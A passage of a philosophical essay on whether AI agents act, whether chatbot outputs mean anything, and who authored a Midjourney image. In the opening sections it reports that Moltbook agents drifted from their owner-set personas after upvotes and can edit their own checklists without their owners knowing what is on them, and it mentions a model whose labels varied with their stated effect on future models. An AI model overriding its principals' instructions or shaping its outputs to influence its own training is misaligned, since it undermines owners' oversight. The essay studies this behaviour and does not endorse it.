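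Carchidi could reply that the input includes everything the model reads, such as its owner's files, the latest posts and its notes from earlier sessions. Unlike Skinner's stimuli, these are all texts that someone can inspect before the agent writes anything. But the input alone doesn't determine what the agent writes, because a model that had learned different things might respond differently to the same texts.

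An agent can change some of its own prompts. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the checklist is an ordinary file that the agent will edit if its owner asks, and the owner can give the agent standing permission to update it when it becomes stale. The agent may then be prompted by text it wrote earlier. The owner's permission started this process, but she may not know what is now on the list.

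The deeper disagreement is about whether reasons are causes. Carchidi thinks that explaining speech by a person's reasons is not causal explanation in the scientific sense, and that calling reasons causes only stretches the word. But if reasons are causes, as Davidson held, a hungry guest who refuses food can be caused to refuse and still be inclined to, because the causes include her wish not to seem greedy. An inclined speaker would then differ from an impelled one in what causes her speech, and the question would be whether anything like a reason causes a model's output. The fact that the output depends on a prompt wouldn't settle this, since people's reasons often come from what others say.

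### Agency that begins with life

Denying that Moltbook's agents act doesn't require claiming that human speech is uncaused. In *Transforming Agency*, the philosophers Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros start from the idea that agency comes from how living things keep themselves going. They set three conditions for agency, which are easiest to see in a bacterium swimming towards sugar.

1. Individuality: the agent is a product of its own activity. A bacterium continually rebuilds the membrane that separates it from its surroundings.
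2. Normativity: the agent generates its own norms or goals. Sugar is good for the bacterium because without food it would fall apart.
3. Interactional asymmetry: the agent is the origin and continuing source of its interaction with its surroundings. A bacterium that swims meets this condition, but one that drifts in a current doesn't.

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a language model fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third. The model's own activity didn't produce it and doesn't directly affect it, and its goals come from outside it. Moltbook's agents are slightly harder to classify than plain chatbots. An agent's own notes and checklists can change what it does later, and a timer lets it start an exchange with another agent. But the owner sets the timer, the notes don't alter the neural network, and nothing the agent posts keeps its computer running.

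They explain why the outputs look purposeful by describing a model as a "library-that-talks", which can take part in "purpose-structured" and "purpose-bounded" tasks although it has no purpose of its own. For example, a letter of complaint has a purpose built into its form. It says what went wrong, what the writer wants and by when. A model can produce each part in the right place because people with complaints wrote the letters in its training data, and the user's request sets the limits of the task. On this view, an agent's manifesto on Moltbook can have the structure of a call to arms even though no one is issuing one.

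Barandiaran and Almendros warn that dismissing language models as just statistical tricks makes it easy to overlook how much they can change human action. A notebook extends a person's memory, and a hammer helps her do what she has already decided to do. A language model can take part earlier, while she is still forming the intention. Someone who begins an email without knowing quite what she wants to say may accept a suggested sentence and find that she now means it. Barandiaran and Almendros call this "midtended" agency, because it is closer to producing an intention than to using an instrument. The owners of Moltbook agents may have had less of it than people who write alongside a chatbot, since many owners saw a post only after it had appeared.

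### A functionalist reply

Functionalists would ask why an agent has to build or maintain itself. A patient whose heart and kidneys have failed may depend on machines that other people built and keep running, but she can still decide to write to her daughter. Someone on hunger strike risks her life for a political goal. A defender of living autonomy can answer that both people are still organisms, and that habits and relationships can give an organism norms that go beyond staying alive. But then survival no longer directly explains why these goals are their own. If habits or relationships can make a goal someone's own, functionalists will ask whether some other self-sustaining pattern of behaviour could do the same in a machine.

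For a functionalist, an agent wants approval if it has a state that does what the wish for approval does in people, whatever produced that state. The state would make the agent seek approval, notice whether it had succeeded and try something else if it had not. *MoltNet* (2026), a study of 148,000 agents on Moltbook, found that agents posted more after one of their posts received many upvotes, and that what they wrote then moved away from their stated personas. One would expect roughly this if the agents wanted approval and that wish had begun to override their owners' descriptions of them.

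But there are other explanations. A popular post attracts comments, which give the agent more to respond to at its next heartbeat. It may also please the owner, who then tells the agent to write another. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving upvotes to some posts at random, hiding the results from owners and keeping the number of comments the same. They could then tell some agents that upvotes no longer affected who saw their posts. If an agent had been using upvotes to reach more readers, it should look for another way. If it kept writing the same sort of post, that would suggest a habit.

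Barandiaran and Almendros could accept such a result and still deny that the agent had a goal of its own, because nothing would be at stake for it if nobody read its posts. Functionalists would reply that having a goal depends only on what the goal does, so nothing has to be at stake for the agent. The experiment could show what the posts were directed at, but not whether a goal must also matter to the one who has it.

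## A name coined by a chatbot: does meaning something require intending it?

The people arguing over Moltbook assumed that the agents' posts at least meant something, but some philosophers deny this. They hold that words have meaning only if whoever produced them had certain intentions, so a chatbot without intentions writes text that means nothing. Others think that some of a chatbot's words plainly do have meaning, and take this as evidence that it has intentions.

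A newly invented name is a good test of both arguments, because a chatbot's ordinary words might get their meaning from the people who used them before. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald told GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name, and give true facts under that name so that the user could guess who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, grew increasingly paranoid, and was involved in the Committee of Public Safety before being executed. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. If it does, and nobody in the training text had used the name for him, it can't have inherited this reference from that text.

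However, the task is a version of the guessing game, so GPT-4 may not have picked anyone before it wrote the name. The quoted facts don't quite single out Robespierre either, since Saint-Just and Couthon also sat on the Committee and were guillotined the same day. A second example avoids this problem by having a model draw a picture out of typed characters, name parts of it, and describe the picture using those names. If it draws two trees and calls the left one "Blenk", the name has a definite thing to refer to, which didn't exist until the model drew it.

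### Bats and boots

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever uses them has certain intentions and other attitudes, and that language models can't plausibly have these. It follows that nothing a chatbot writes has a literal meaning, whether the words are old or new.

They support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she sees the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they take her to be talking about sports equipment. Most people would still judge that she said something false. What "bat" refers to therefore depends on what she meant, even when her listeners reasonably understand something else.

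Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words. A string of letters could mean anything in some possible language, so something has to settle which language a speaker is using. For example, "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian English. Intention alone is not enough, because Sita can't say this in Toronto and expect anyone to look in the car.

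The attitudes can be implicit. Sita doesn't think about linguistic conventions before she speaks. She has one concept for the animal and another for the cricket bat, and she intends to talk about the animal in the sense that the first concept explains why she says "bat". Allowing implicit attitudes makes the first premise more believable, but also makes the standard easier for a machine to meet.

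### Whether models could have such intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the second premise partly by pointing to how models encode text. Tokens often don't match units of meaning, and the network represents each one by a vector, or list of numbers. "Bat" gets the same vector in a text about caves as in one about cricket. They infer that no state involving this vector could settle which kind of bat a model meant. But the vector is the same only at the first step. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), explain that each layer of the network then updates a word's vector using the words before it. In later layers, "bat" can have different vectors in the two texts.

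Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that the same kind of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and that training teaches a language model only to predict tokens. If it has any implicit beliefs, they say, these are about which tokens go together. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be a good way to predict text. They describe a network that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. A probe predicted from the network's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

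This comes close to meeting Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own requirement for an implicit belief, that internal units correspond to the parts of something and vary with them. They could object that vectors, like words, can be interpreted in endless ways, but the same is true of firing neurons, and they don't conclude that people lack concepts. The Othello result shows that training on prediction alone doesn't rule out a chatbot having a concept of bats, though it doesn't show that a chatbot has one.

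They also argue that the wordings Sita can choose among all express the same belief, whereas a model's random sampling may produce contradictory answers. This contrast is incomplete, because on some questions GPT-4o often changed its wording without changing its answer. Inconsistency is also poor evidence of meaninglessness, since a student who guesses "seven" on Monday and "nine" on Tuesday has given a meaningful answer both times.

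### How readers learn from the outputs

If chatbots' outputs are meaningless, it is puzzling that people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling over sand happens to leave a trail that looks like writing. If the trail looked like "A bat is stuck in the window", Sita would automatically read it as a sentence and think of one kind of bat or the other. In effect, she would be pretending that a competent English speaker had written it, though she would readily admit that the trail itself meant nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call what she attributes to the trail "ersatz meaning", and think that chatbots' outputs have only this kind of meaning.

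The pretence can be useful. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot replies that bats can. On this view, there is no fact about whether "bats" in the reply means the animals or the sports equipment. The user takes it to mean the animals because the reply would otherwise be irrelevant and obviously false, and because she is more likely to learn something from that reading.

This explains how readers choose an interpretation, but it is less successful at explaining why that interpretation is so often true. Someone who found the ant's trail would have no reason to check the window. A chatbot's reply is a better guide to flying mammals because its training text came from people who knew about them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave open how readers gain knowledge from a source that, on their view, makes no assertions. Their opponents think the chatbot's connection to human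 writers gives its words real meaning.

### Libraries and photocopiers

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have already written. Lederman and Mahowald develop this idea into a view they call "bibliotechnism", adding that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. On this view, a model's words could have only derivative meaning, like the words on a photocopy. If a page about Shakespeare flies into a malfunctioning photocopier, the copy is still about Shakespeare, although nobody intended to make it. So a text can be meaningful even if nobody produced it intentionally.

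Models also write sentences that nobody has written before, which a photocopier can't do. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swaps in another name from its files, giving "Plato was born in 1564". The result is false, but it is still meaningful because its words come from earlier texts and the swap preserves the sentence's structure. They think language models do something similar on a much larger scale. A model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish, so the outputs of real models make sense partly because their training text does. A program that picked words at random would produce a sentence only by luck, and Lederman and Mahowald don't count such a sentence as meaningful.

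Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply by imagining a language, English*, with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. A model trained on English* texts with the same statistical patterns would learn the same internal numbers and write the same replies, so they conclude that models respond to those patterns and not to intelligibility. But a photocopier would also make identical copies of an English page and an English* page, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies usually have meaning. Each copy presumably means what its original meant, and the same could be true of the two models' replies. Their better objection is that a copy keeps its meaning only if the copying doesn't change the text too much, and language models change it a lot.

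"Marion Starlight" is a problem for bibliotechnism even if the rest of the account works, because nobody had called Robespierre that before, so the model had no earlier use to copy. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with the reply that most of what models write is meaningful but their new names are not. This reply would preserve the comparison with libraries, but it would mean denying that some apparently meaningful text has meaning.

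### Whose intention might supply the reference

People might supply what the training text can't. In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler imagines sharing an email account with his son, also named Samuel. Both get messages from Bank of America that begin "Message for SAMUEL". Each message is for one of them, although nobody at the bank had either man in mind. Wheeler meant himself when he filled in the bank's form, and the bank's computer then generated the messages. He attributes the reference to a project that the bank shares with its customers, not to any one person's thought.

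Wheeler explains ChatGPT's outputs in a similar way. He says a thermostat displays a truth when it shows the temperature, even though it has no intentions, because its designers built it to do this, just as ChatGPT's designers built it to give true and relevant answers. He rejects the philosopher Steffen Koch's suggestion that a model picks up names from its training text much as people pick them up from one another. He thinks training uses the text only as data about sequences of words, as someone might count how often "and" occurs in works of philosophy. The human origin of the text still matters to him, since he holds that an accidental duplicate of a language model would state no truths.

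No record connects "Marion Starlight" with Robespierre the way a form connects each "Samuel" with a customer. But people can name someone without knowing who that person is. In Victorian London, people used "Jack the Ripper" to name whoever had committed certain murders. Similarly, a user who asks for a disguised biography could intend the new name to stand for whoever the text best describes.

Lederman and Mahowald object that the name would still refer to Robespierre if a program had produced the prompt by chance, with no user intending anything. They raise a related problem for appeals to the designers' intentions. One team might build a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another might build the same model as a chatbot. Lederman and Mahowald think it would be odd if only the chatbot team's model could produce meaningful text.

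It may not be so odd, since what the states of Dennett and Haugeland's drinks machine were about also depended on how people used it. Judgments about a randomly generated prompt are too uncertain to be strong evidence. In the actual case, a user wrote the prompt and OpenAI had built GPT-4 to respond to such requests. Their intentions could explain why the name refers to Robespierre, so the fact that it refers to him doesn't show that GPT-4 had an intention of its own.

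Readers are a less promising source of meaning. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) that what a text means depends on what an interpreter could learn from it. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a frog that evolved to make a croak that sounds like "rain" only on nights before rain. A listener could learn about the weather from the frog, but the croak would not be an English word.

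Even if users can supply a reference for a chatbot's name, a person who coins a name can make a kind of mistake that this account leaves out. Suppose a woman playing the same game picks Saint-Just but confuses him with Robespierre, so that most of her facts fit Robespierre better. Her "Marion Starlight" still refers to Saint-Just, but she has described him wrongly. If the name referred to whoever best fit the text, she couldn't make this mistake. Researchers could look for such mistakes in a model that keeps a private note of whom it picked. If the note named Saint-Just and the model later corrected its facts to fit him, the note would play much the same role as the woman's intention.

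Finding intentions in a model wouldn't show that all its outputs had meaning either. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of someone who knows no French but pronounces French sentences phonetically. She has beliefs and desires, but that doesn't settle whether the sentences mean anything when she says them.

### The interpretationist explanation

The simplest explanation of the new name is that GPT-4 introduced it the way people introduce names. On a standard theory, which Lederman and Mahowald take from the philosopher Saul Kripke, someone introduces a name by intending to use it for a particular thing. If models have intentions, the same theory can explain how they introduce names.

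If interpretationism is true, models could have intentions. On this view, defended by Dennett and Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald judge such an explanation by how accurate its predictions are, how wide a range of circumstances it covers, and how easy the predictions are to derive. A falling apple has no desire to reach the ground, because attributing one, though easy, predicts far less than the theory of gravity does.

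A language model does better on this test. Suppose a user tells it that Lu is a professor of French history, and it then says that Lu reads French and holds office hours. Anyone can predict these statements by supposing that the model believes what the user said. The model's internal numbers also explain the statements, but nobody could use them to make the prediction. The same method can work even when the model invents a detail. If it says without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, an interpreter can predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge.

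Attributing an intention to the model also lets us predict how it will use the new name. If the model means Robespierre by "Marion Starlight", it should answer, when asked, that Starlight came from Arras and practised law. If its answers fitted Robespierre at one moment and Saint-Just at the next, the attribution would explain very little. GPT-4o was often inconsistent in this way when it played twenty questions.

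Lederman and Mahowald conclude that new names provide some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions as interpretationists understand them. They don't think having these states requires consciousness or much intelligence, since many philosophers also attribute them to fish and spiders. But the evidence will not persuade someone like Keshet, who holds that successful prediction shows only how we model a system. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny there is any reference to explain. Even interpretationists may not need the argument from names, because they could decide whether the model has intentions from its answers about Starlight, without first settling whether the name refers to anyone.

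### What a chatbot wants

A generous interpreter may still find very few intentions in a chatbot. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, adopts Dennett's approach partly to give models the benefit of the doubt. He asked ChatGPT where Balzac got married, and it named Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It also gave fitting answers when he asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was, and where Sally should go to see the town where her favourite author, Balzac, got married. Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted these answers without attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac got married in Berdychiv. The belief was not very secure, since ChatGPT answered Paris in another trial.

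He is much less willing to attribute desires. On Dennett's approach, an interpreter attributes the desires a system ought to have, given its needs. Like the Kantians, Frankish contrasts language models with living things. A model has no needs that it could meet by informing or advising anyone, so he credits it with a single basic desire, to play what he calls the "chat game". The aim is to give replies that are cooperative by human conversational standards. Similarly, a chess computer wants only to play chess. ChatGPT named Berdychiv because it wanted to play and believed this was a good move. Naming the city was an intentional action, but in Frankish's view ChatGPT was not telling him anything.

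So a chatbot could refer to Robespierre without communicating, as a person who plays the guessing game just to play still means someone by the name she makes up. But attributing only one desire to a chatbot, the desire to give cooperative replies, now looks too strict. Frankish attributes more desires to people because their speech is part of a much larger pattern of behaviour, and AI agents now do much more than chat. For example, Claude Opus 4.8's labels depended on the effect that, according to the prompt, they would have on future models. A desire to give cooperative replies doesn't obviously predict this.

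Goldstein and Levinstein regard the behaviour of AI agents as striking new evidence, but leave the question open. They think beliefs and desires require both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. A coding agent seems to have such dispositions when it divides a job into parts, runs tests and tries again after a failure. However, its goals come from the user's prompt, it typically keeps no memory between sessions, and its training and instructions may conflict.

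Goldstein and Levinstein's most serious worry is that a slight change in a prompt can produce very different behaviour. One possible reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own goals. This would fit the case of "Marion Starlight", because the model uses the name only in the conversation where it introduced it. They also consider whether the varied behaviour might serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user.

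Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands and answers questions, rather than from a theory of belief. They conclude that it is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, using assumptions about how such abilities depend on other mental states. They also criticise two common arguments against this conclusion. They argue that a system that predicts text may do more than that, just as being a basketball player doesn't make Michael Jordan only a basketball player. Bizarre mistakes, they say, don't show that a system has no mind, since children make them constantly.

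By their method, we would observe that GPT-4 coined a name for someone and conclude that it had an intention, because naming someone in this way takes one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reply that the observation assumes what the argument is supposed to prove, because the ant's trail also looks like a sentence. Sita stops attributing meaning to the trail once she thinks about how the ant made it, whereas many people who know how ChatGPT works still say that it answers them. But this difference shows only that people find it hard to stop describing ChatGPT that way.

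### What each side would have to give up

Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to give up the ordinary idea that chatbots say false things. If a chatbot writes that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat, on their view it has said nothing, true or false. They would also need to explain why, if the intentions of the bank's staff and customers give the message for Samuel a meaning, the intentions of OpenAI's staff and users can't do the same for ChatGPT's replies.

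Defenders of the library view must either deny that names coined by a chatbot refer to anything or give up the claim that all of a model's meaning comes from its training text. If they give up that claim, they can still deny that models have intentions, but they must explain how something without intentions can introduce a name that refers.

Interpretationists can keep the standard account of naming if they drop the requirement that an intention matter to whoever has it. They would also have to accept that learning more about a model's internal workings might not change their verdict if its behaviour stayed the same. Frankish can keep that account too, but he has to say that a chatbot never gives anyone advice, even when people follow what it says.

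Cappelen and Dever would have to stop treating "ChatGPT answered my question" as a neutral starting point, since their opponents dispute it. Those who credit the user or the designers with the reference avoid attributing any intention to the model. But they must accept that the same words from an identical model could name Robespierre if a person had asked for them, and nobody if the prompt and the model both arose by chance.

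## An image made from hundreds of prompts: whose intentional action is it?

If users can supply the purpose behind a chatbot's words, they may be able to do the same for a picture. In 2022, Jason Allen won first prize for digital art at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which he made with Midjourney, a service that generates images from text. The picture shows robed figures standing in a grand hall before a huge round opening onto a bright landscape. When Allen tried to register the copyright, officials had to work out which parts of the picture were his, so the record describes how he made it in unusual detail.

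### Allen's 624 prompts

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* (2023), Allen said he had entered revisions and prompts "at least 624 times". He began with a general description of the subject and added a second one to combine with it. Then he added terms for the genre, tone, colours, composition and period, and for how lifelike the picture should look. He has never revealed the wording, saying that doing so could be like explaining a magic trick.

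Midjourney returned four pictures for each prompt, so 624 prompts would have produced 2,496. Allen chose one, used a feature that generates four variations on a picture's style and composition, and picked one of those. In Photoshop, he removed a crack in the floor, a deformed tower, and dark marks in the city and the sky. Finally, he enlarged the picture with Gigapixel AI.

Allen's application didn't mention Midjourney, but the Office knew about the prize and asked him how he had made the picture. It was willing to consider registering his own changes if he excluded what Midjourney had generated. He refused, and in September 2023 the Office's Review Board rejected his claim for the last time. The Board did not decide whether his Photoshop edits would qualify for copyright by themselves, because it didn't know enough about them.

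Allen sued in federal court in Colorado. He asked for judgment without a trial in August 2025, and the government did the same in January 2026. Myers (2026) reports in *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* that the case is still pending.

### Why the Office thinks prompts give too little control

Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. In January 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office's report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* concluded that prompts alone don't give users enough control over the expression, given the technology then generally available. The Office regards a prompt as an instruction that conveys an idea and leaves the system to fill in the rest.

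As an example, the US Copyright Office prompted an AI for a picture of a cat in a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. According to Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report*, the result included details that the prompt hadn't specified, such as a hand and the clothes under the robe. The Office also denied that revising a prompt many times makes someone an author. In a 1991 case about a telephone directory, the Supreme Court had held that hard work alone does not earn a copyright.

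*Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. Copyright Office's brief in Allen's case, gives more examples. When someone gave Midjourney the prompt "white bunny with low ears, rainbow background, love, cute, happy", several of the rabbits had upright ears, one was missing an ear, and at least one looked unhappy. The brief compares Allen to a collector who commissions a painting, gives general directions and looks at several attempts before accepting one.

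Users can still own what they add. Publishers Weekly's *New Government Report Addresses Copyrightability of AI Works* reports that the US Copyright Office allows copyright in a creative selection or arrangement of generated material and in creative changes to it. For example, the Office registered the text of Kris Kashtanova's comic *Zarya of the Dawn* and the arrangement of its pictures, but not the pictures, which came from Midjourney.

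In 2025, the Office also registered an image by the creator of Invoke, an image-generation tool. PC Gamer's *AI-generated images still can't be copyrighted* attributes the decision to sufficient human authorship. The creator had repeatedly selected and regenerated parts of the picture, so he could replace one area and keep the rest. The government says that Allen could only accept or reject each picture as a whole.

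That is slightly too strong, because the variations feature let Allen carry a picture he liked into another round. The government also says there is no sign that his first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the 624th, but they could have affected what he typed. In his complaint, as quoted by the design magazine BluPrint, he says he noted the results of each word and its position, and learned when Midjourney ignored his instructions. He estimates that he spent more than 110 hours on this. People often learn to control things this way without understanding how they work, but while Allen's prompts remain secret, nobody can check how much control he gained.

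In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court took a more generous view of prompting. The case concerned a picture of a young woman that a man named Li had made with Stable Diffusion, another image generator. Li had chosen the prompts and settings and adjusted them until he was satisfied, and the court found that the picture reflected his judgment and taste. It described this as a person using a tool, and said that the model had no free will and could not be an author.

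### Human authorship and machine action

These decisions concern how much a person contributed, so they don't settle whether the machine acts. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, named his own AI system as the creator of a picture, but even his case left this question open. PetaPixel's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear AI Image Copyright Case* (2026) reports that courts ruled against him in 2023 and 2025, and that the Supreme Court then declined to take the case, leaving those rulings in place.

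The appeal court concluded from the wording of the Copyright Act that an author must be human, because copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and some rights can pass to a widow or widower. This reasoning would apply equally to a machine that had intentions. In 2018, another court rejected a copyright claim brought in the name of a monkey that had photographed itself. It held that similar terms in the Act exclude animals, so it didn't matter whether the monkey had pressed the button intentionally.

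The law may also recognise someone as the author of a result they did not intend. Allen cites *Alfred Bell v. Catalda*, a 1951 case about engraved copies of old paintings, in which a court suggested that an engraver whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder could adopt the altered line and copyright it. The government replies that the remark was not part of the ruling and that it concerns a person's own accidents rather than a machine-generated picture.

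### A generator as a garden

Young and Terrone (2024), in *Growing the Image*, reject the two usual descriptions of Midjourney, as an agent and as a tool.

Young and Terrone argue against the philosopher Claire Anscomb, who calls image generators agents that may deserve some credit for a work even though they aren't creative. In Young and Terrone's example, one person pours wine into a glass while another photographs the splashes. Neither controls the ripples, but the wine deserves no credit for the photographs. Anscomb's defenders could say that Midjourney, unlike wine, carries out a procedure. Young and Terrone answer that a person and a procedure are agents in such different senses that they can't be co-authors.

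The difference between the two doesn't by itself rule out their working together, since a shepherd and a sheepdog do so with very different abilities. A better objection is that a sheepdog has aims and a procedure may not. But the comparison with wine overlooks that training adjusted Midjourney to turn noise into pictures that fit a description, whereas nothing adjusted the wine to make attractive ripples. Midjourney's pictures could therefore be directed to some degree even if Midjourney deserves no credit for them.

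Young and Terrone argue that Midjourney shouldn't be called a tool because its user controls so little. A drum machine runs without constant attention, but it is unpredictable only when it is broken. Midjourney is unpredictable even when it works properly. Watercolour also spreads unpredictably, but the painter still decides where each object goes and how large it is. A Midjourney user can ask for a tall sunflower, but not for one that takes up exactly a third of the picture.

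Young and Terrone think an image generator is like a plot of land. A gardener who sows sunflowers gets sunflowers, but she can't shape each flower as she could shape clay. She prunes, waits to see what grows, and decides what to do next. Young and Terrone call both gardens and image generators artistic media, and they count the difficulties of working with a medium as part of it. Marble is hard to carve but stays as the sculptor leaves it, whereas a garden keeps growing. Midjourney users have only weak control over their pictures, but Young and Terrone think it is enough for self-expression.

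Young and Terrone consider the objection that Jackson Pollock also had weak control when he dripped and threw paint. They reply that painters can choose whether to work unpredictably, while users of generative AI cannot. Their reply was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. Newer models, released since early 2025, let users edit a picture with instructions in ordinary language, though the government's brief sets these models aside. Someone who can ask for a narrower sleeve and keep everything else is less like a gardener and more like a designer with an assistant. The garden comparison therefore fits Allen's way of working better than it fits generative AI in general.

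The Copyright Office also compared Allen to a gardener, but used the comparison against him. It cited a 2011 ruling that a wildflower garden in Chicago did not qualify for copyright because it owed most of its form to nature. The ruling is compatible with Young and Terrone's view that gardening can be an art, because a person can make a garden intentionally without deciding where each petal will grow.

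Unpredictability is also different from lack of control. Suppose a user runs the same prompt twice, with the same seed and on the same hardware. The second time, she can predict every detail of the picture, but she has no more control over those details than she had the first time.

### Whether creativity requires intention

Some philosophers deny that an image generator can be creative. Helliwell (2025) sets out their argument in *Creativity, Agency, and AI*. They hold that creativity requires agency, which is the capacity for intentional action, and that intentional action requires mental states, which machines are unlikely to have. Lindsay Brainard, one of the sceptics cited in Cross's *Tool, Collaborator, or Participant*, argues that current systems lack agency and curiosity.

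Helliwell rejects the assumption that the kind of agency relevant to creativity is a capacity for intentional action. She argues that a minimal teleological account of agency, which requires only some kind of direction towards an end, satisfies the reasons for including agency in an account of creativity.

A snow crystal may be new and beautiful, but we don't call the cloud that made it creative, because nothing in the cloud was directed towards making something beautiful. Such direction is a weaker condition than intention, and an image generator might meet it because of its training. Evolution might also count as creative by this standard, which some people would accept and others would take as a reason to require more than direction. But even if Helliwell is right that Midjourney designed a sleeve creatively, it would not follow that Midjourney intended the sleeve to look that way.

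### The opera scene and the sleeve

An action can be intentional under one description and not another, so we don't have to give a single verdict on Allen's picture. He intentionally made a picture and intentionally removed the crack in the floor. If he asked for an opera scene, he also intentionally made a picture of one, even though Midjourney started from random noise.

The government points out, however, that Allen has not claimed to have specified the number of people, the types or colours of their dresses, or the position of the light sources. Suppose one sleeve has a wide cuff and someone asks him why he gave it one. He could truthfully say that he didn't know it would have one until he saw it. He learned about the cuff by looking at the screen, as Anscombe's detective learns what is in the shopper's basket by looking.

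Photographers also produce details they didn't plan. William Henry Fox Talbot, one of the inventors of photography, noted in the 1840s that a photographer may discover things in his picture long afterwards that he hadn't noticed, such as an inscription on a building. The photographer in this example photographed the building intentionally, but not the inscription.

*When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* (Brooks, 2026) explains that Allen compares Midjourney to a camera and relies on an 1884 Supreme Court case about a portrait of Oscar Wilde. But the photographer in that case, Napoleon Sarony, had posed Wilde and arranged the costume, background and lighting, so he intended many of the details that made the portrait distinctive. Talbot's inscription is a better parallel for the cuff, though the inscription appeared in the photograph because it was on the building, whereas the cuff depended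 on Midjourney's training and the initial noise.

A painter can produce unplanned details too. In a story told by Sextus Empiricus, the painter Apelles was unable to paint the foam on a horse's mouth, so he gave up and threw his sponge at the picture. The mark looked just like foam. Apelles threw the sponge intentionally, but he did not paint the foam intentionally. Pollock, by contrast, practised his technique and said he could largely control the flow of the paint. He could intend a certain kind of line without intending the position of every drop. If Allen had learned how particular words affected the colours or tone, he may have resembled Pollock in those respects but Apelles with the cuff.

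When an artist has a human assistant, a detail that the artist didn't plan may be the assistant's intentional action. Arielli's *On Vector Agency* describes Daniel Druet, who sculpted wax figures for the artist Maurizio Cattelan. French courts rejected Druet's claim to be their author, but he still shaped the faces intentionally. If Allen didn't intend the cuff, the only other candidate is Midjourney. Arielli attributes agency without authorship to generative systems, but he means that they help steer the result, which doesn't require an intention. Perhaps nobody intended the cuff, just as nobody intends the ripples in a glass of wine.

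### Choosing one picture from thousands

Allen didn't intentionally give the sleeve a wide cuff by choosing the picture, because the cuff was already there. But choosing is also an action, and if he noticed the cuff and preferred it to a narrow one, he kept it intentionally, as Apelles could intentionally leave the foam where it was. If Allen never noticed the cuff, he didn't keep it intentionally either.

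Allen might be responsible for more than he changed, like Frankfurt's coasting driver, who guides the car by being ready to intervene. He removed a crack he didn't like, so he would presumably have changed an ugly cuff as well. He therefore guided the finished picture to some extent, at least the parts he inspected. But he couldn't intervene while Midjourney was generating the picture, so he didn't guide that process in Frankfurt's sense.

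The philosopher Elliott Sober uses a child's toy to distinguish selecting a thing from selecting it for a property. The toy sorts balls by size, and only the smallest reach the bottom. If the smallest balls are all green, the toy selects green balls, but for their size, not their colour. Similarly, Allen may have selected a picture with a wide cuff because of its lighting, not the cuff.

Choosing one picture from 2,496 can determine only a small number of its details. Suppose Allen wanted a particular result for each of eleven yes-or-no details, such as whether the cuff was wide, and each detail was independent and equally likely to come out either way. There are 2¹¹, or 2,048, possible combinations, so he could expect about one of the pictures to match. With twenty such details, there are over a million combinations, and he would almost certainly have to accept some details he didn't want.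 An elaborate picture has far more than twenty details, so most of them can't be the result of his choice.

A patient user could put much more of her own purpose into a picture by repeatedly developing one result than by choosing the best of thousands. If each round offers four variations on the last choice, one choice can settle up to two yes-or-no details. If later variations keep those details, ten rounds could settle twenty of them with only forty pictures. Plant breeders use repeated selection to produce flowers that would almost never appear in a single sowing. The record shows that Allen used variations near the end, but not whether he used them throughout.

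### Direction in the picture and in its use

Allen concedes in his court filing that choosing a shell on a beach may not make someone its owner. A woman might take a shell home to use as a soap dish, but her purpose doesn't explain its shape. If Allen asked for an opera scene, his purpose helps explain why the picture shows one. If he had wanted a harbour, he would have typed different words and kept a different picture. His steering therefore directed some of the output itself, as well as his use of it. But if he would have kept the picture whether a cuff was wide or narrow, the cuff's width is more like the shell's shape.

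Arielli finds another source of direction in what the model has learned. A request for an Impressionist garden may produce water lilies because Monet's paintings strongly influence the model. He compares this influence to a vector, which has a direction and a strength. A river also has both, but it doesn't flow in order to reach the sea. Likewise, a strong tendency to produce water lilies doesn't show that the model produced them because of what they would bring about.

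Some artists use generators because they don't want to determine the details. Cross distinguishes using AI to produce a picture, as Allen did, from using it to explore how a model represents the world. For example, Sofia Crespo has asked an image generator for pictures of endangered and extinct species, and the results look very little like the real animals. An artist working this way intentionally finds out what the model will produce, which she can do only by leaving the details to it.
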